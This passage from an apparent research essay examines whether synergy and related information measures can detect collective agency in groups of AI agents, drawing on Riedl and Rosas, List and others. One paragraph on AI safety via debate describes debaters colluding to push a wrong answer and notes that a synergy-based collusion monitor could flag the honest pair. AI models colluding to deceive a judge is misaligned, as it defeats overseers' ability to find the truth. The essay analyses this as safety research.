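An AND gate, which switches on only when both its inputs are on, has synergy but no goal. Riedl and Rosas calculate its synergy as the most information a message could give about the output without revealing anything about either input alone. If the inputs are independent coin flips, the best such message is whether they match. When they differ, the output is off, and when they match, it is on half the time. Knowing whether they match reduces the uncertainty about the output from 0.811 bits to 0.5 bits, so the synergy is 0.311 bits.

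Scores that involve time can also mislead, so the problem remains even if one objects that a gate has no history and emergence is supposed to unfold over time. Suppose agents A and B are meant to make the same move. Their moves are otherwise random, so one agent's move never reveals whether the two match. After a round in which they match, there is a one in ten chance that they mismatch in the next round by bad luck. The macro variable is whether they match, and the table shows what happens when they recover from a mismatch at different rates.

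| Chance of recovering in the next round | Rounds in which they match | Ψ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.531 |
| 50% | 83% | 0.093 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |

The first pair has the highest score, although nothing moves its agents towards a match. The third pair corrects its mismatches as quickly as chance allows, but it scores zero because whether its agents match now doesn't help predict whether they will match next. Ψ is high when a macro variable persists, but a group with a goal tries to keep its errors from persisting.

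An investigator could still find synergy in the third pair by choosing a different target. If A makes the corrections, A has to switch exactly when the two moves differ. Together, the moves provide 0.469 bits of information about whether A switches, while neither provides any alone. But the investigator would choose this target only after guessing that the pair's goal is to match.

Synergy can also serve a goal that belongs to just one member. Riedl and Rosas discuss an experiment by Riedl and Ben Weidmann in which people answered questions alone and with an AI model. The model's help improved people's results even on questions that it could not answer by itself. Riedl and Rosas attribute this to synergy and conclude that only the humans were adapting to their partner. The estimated benefit was about zero for people with no measured ability to reason about other minds. This looks more like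 one agent using a tool well than a new agent made of a person and a model.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes between dangerous capabilities and dangerous goals that emerge in a group. Synergy about a task's outcome is evidence about capability. But whoever ran the analysis chose the task, so the score can't show whether the group was pursuing it.

The gate and the drifting pair would also fail a fairly modest requirement for agency. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems into three classes. Class I systems react without memory, class II systems have internal states but process information by a fixed rule, and class III systems change their own rule in response to what has happened. They argue that a system must be in class III to be an agent, but that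 this is not sufficient. Neither the gate nor the drifting pair changes its rule. The classes can be hard to apply, because Kagan and colleagues give on/off thermostats as an example of class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, as an example of class II.

### Unified groups with low scores

Suppose ten identical copies of a navigation model steer one vehicle to a charging station, and the vehicle makes whichever move most of them choose. If someone blocks the road, all ten switch to the same new route. The group pursues a goal and adapts to obstacles, but any one copy's state predicts the vehicle's next move as well as all ten states together, so the synergy is zero under any measure with non-negative atoms.

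The vehicle stays on course even if up to four of the ten copies go wrong. No single copy is that reliable, which is a reason to regard the group as a collective agent rather than a single agent running ten times. Riedl and Rosas note that redundancy makes a system robust, while the failure of one part can destroy synergy. A group that has to keep pursuing its goal while members crash and restart therefore has good reason to avoid depending on synergy.

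A team run by one planner can also have no synergy. If nine workers carry out the planner's orders and remember nothing else, the planner's state predicts the team's next moves as well as all ten states do. In this case, the planner is more plausibly the only agent, and the workers are its tools. The synergy score could be zero whether or not this is true, but an experimenter could test it by replacing the planner. If the new planner reads the old plan from a shared file and continues with it, the goal belongs to more than one member.

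This matters for AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two models argue opposite sides of a question to help a judge find the truth. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that debate could fail if the debaters colluded and became a collective agent with some other aim. If both debaters secretly pushed the same wrong answer, they would provide redundant information about the verdict. Honest debaters who bring different evidence could well have more synergy, so an overseer who used synergy to detect collusion might suspect the wrong pair.

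Synergy is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for collective agency, unless we define a collective agent as a group whose members contribute different information. A high score can still be evidence of collective agency, but only to the extent that collective agents score high more often than other groups. Suppose 60% of collective agents and 40% of other groups pass some threshold. If a group had a 10% probability of being a collective agent before the test, passing would raise that to only about 14%. Nobody has measured these rates, but uncoupled agents and random systems can also score high, so there is little reason to expect a large gap between them.

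### What philosophers require of a group agent

The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for an intentional agent, building on earlier work with Philip Pettit. An agent has representational states, which encode how things are; motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and the ability to act on its environment to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. These conditions don't depend on what the agent is made of, so a company could meet them, as could a person.

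Interpretationists such as Deborah Tollefsen have a less demanding standard. Like Dennett in his account of the intentional stance, they hold that to be an agent is to be successfully interpretable as one. List treats successful interpretation only as good evidence that the three conditions hold. If an agent-level model of a system outperformed a component-level model, interpretationists would therefore count the system as an agent on that basis alone, while List would take the result as strong evidence that it is one.

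List also argues that we are provisionally justified in believing in group agents when we can't explain a group's behaviour without them, just as we are justified in believing in gravity. He gives firms and states as examples, because economists and political scientists explain them as rational actors. He doesn't count pedestrians on a street, workers on strike or villagers who cooperate on a public good. The strikers and villagers may share intentions and act together, but the agents are still the individuals. For List, then, a high coordination score would not be enough to show group agency, even if the score were free of error.

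List's account does include a kind of irreducibility that an investigator can measure. Suppose three agents review a program, and the team releases it only if a majority thinks it is correct and a majority thinks it is safe. A thinks it is both, B thinks it is correct but unsafe, and C thinks it is safe but incorrect. Both conditions are met, so the team releases the program, although two of its three members think it should not. List cites formal results, including his work with Pettit, showing that a rational group's view on a question will not in general be a function of its members' views on that question. In extreme cases, no member shares the group's view.

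If all six votes are coin flips, the team releases a quarter of the programs, so its decision has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Knowing what each member would decide alone leaves 0.322 bits of that unexplained, but would leave none if the members had voted directly on whether to release. This conditional information measures the irreducibility that List describes. Synergy, the information the members together carry about the decision beyond the sum of what each carries alone, doesn't measure it. Synergy is 0.416 bits in the team with two questions and slightly higher, at 0.434 bits, for three members who flip coins and take a simple majority on one question.

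Even this irreducibility can be fragile. If B realises that the team is about to release a program that B considers unsafe, B can block the release by voting that the program is also incorrect. An observer who assumed the team's recorded judgements were sincere would conclude that the team doubted the code's correctness. A component-level model that included B's aims would explain the vote better.

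Other philosophers set requirements that are harder to measure. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a tradition, including John Searle, Raimo Tuomela and Michael Bratman, that bases group agency on shared intentions and joint commitments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* explains that intentions are of interest because individuals use them to guide their actions and to coordinate with others and with their future selves. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: purposive flexibility, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment.

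| Requirement | Tests that bear on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | Information that the group's shared state carries about the world; probes of members' internal activity | Whether the group uses the information as a belief |
| Motivations | Goal-directedness scores; recovery after a disturbance | Which of several fitting goals is the group's |
| Capacity to act on both | Changing the group's information or its environment | Whether one member does all the work |
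| Successful interpretation | Agent-level against component-level models | Whether an untested component-level model would do better |
| Shared intentions | No score; members' messages and probes give indirect evidence | Whether members mean the same thing by "we" |
| Commitment | Tests of consistency over time | Whether the group treats its plans as binding |
| Acquiescence and an authorised voice | None | Who accepted the arrangement, and whether that acceptance counts |

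An experimenter can help test the first row by writing in a team's shared file that the charging station has moved when it hasn't. A team that uses the file as its belief should then head for the wrong place. The last row can't be tested from logs, because authorisation depends on what members accept and on who is entitled to speak for them. Two teams could produce identical logs even if only one had authorised its spokesman. It also isn't clear what acquiescence would mean for a language model that follows its prompt.

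Consciousness is a separate question from agency, although the measures overlap. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) accepts that corporations and states can be agents but tentatively argues from integrated information theory that they are not conscious. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that groups could, at least in principle, have the kind of integration that consciousness might require. On List's view, a group can be an agent without the integration that integrated information theory requires for consciousness, so a low integration score would not rule out agency.

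### The ladder of evidence

Riedl and Rosas rank claims about synergy on a ladder with five rungs. In practice, the rungs ask for roughly the following:

1. Detection: the score is higher than chance and a suitable null model would produce.
2. Localisation: the investigator can say which parts or links are responsible.
3. Causal identification: an intervention shows what changes the property, or what the property changes.
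4. Control: the investigator can raise or lower it deliberately.
5. Prediction: the theory correctly forecasts a new case.

Most of the tests reach only the first or second rung when the investigator has nothing but a log.

| Tests | Rung with a log alone | How to climb higher |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy, O-information and Ψ | Detection, or localisation if scored by pair | Cut a link or replay old feedback (causal identification) |
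| Effective information | Detection | Actually reset the group to each state (causal identification) |
| Boundary searches | Localisation | Change one member's contents and trace the effects (causal identification) |
| Agent-level against component-level models | Detection | Change the rules and score the models without refitting (prediction) |
| Goal-directedness scores | Detection | Move the reward (causal identification) or give the group a new goal (control) |
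| Coherence tests | Detection, mainly of incoherence | Replace members or edit a shared file (causal identification) |

Evidence for collective agency need not arrive in order, from the lowest level to the highest. A model that treats a team as a single agent might forecast the team's behaviour under new rules before anyone knows which members produce that behaviour.

Riedl and Rosas place Riedl's guessing-game experiments on every rung, which is generous. Riedl randomised the prompts, so differences between the groups' scores show the effects of the prompts, but not the effects of synergy. For control, Riedl and Rosas cite the prompt to think about other agents, but that prompt raised only some of the scores. For prediction, they cite a conjecture, not yet confirmed, that text requiring more reasoning about other minds should raise synergy in a language model's synergistic core but not elsewhere.

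The work on attention heads more plausibly reaches the third rung, because disabling the synergistic heads changed what the models could do. The human–AI experiment does not demonstrate control, because the researchers measured people's ability to reason about other minds but did not manipulate it. Riedl and Rosas also warn that synergy describes a system's behaviour, which need not come from a mechanism in which many parts interact at once.

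Another problem is that the ladder ranks how well the evidence supports a claim, whatever the claim is. Researchers could detect synergy in a team, trace it to two members, switch it off, restore it and predict it in the next team without testing whether the team has a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues similarly complain that earlier work on emergence either measures it without criteria for when collective agency exists or applies only to specific domains.

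The same steps work better if the claim is about a goal from the start. For the vehicle with ten navigators, an investigator could first detect that it returns to its route after being pushed off it. Replacing the navigators one at a time would show whether the destination is stored in one of them, in all of them or in a shared file. If it is in the file, editing the line that contains it should send the vehicle somewhere else. The investigator could then predict which way the vehicle will turn at a junction that none of the navigators has seen.
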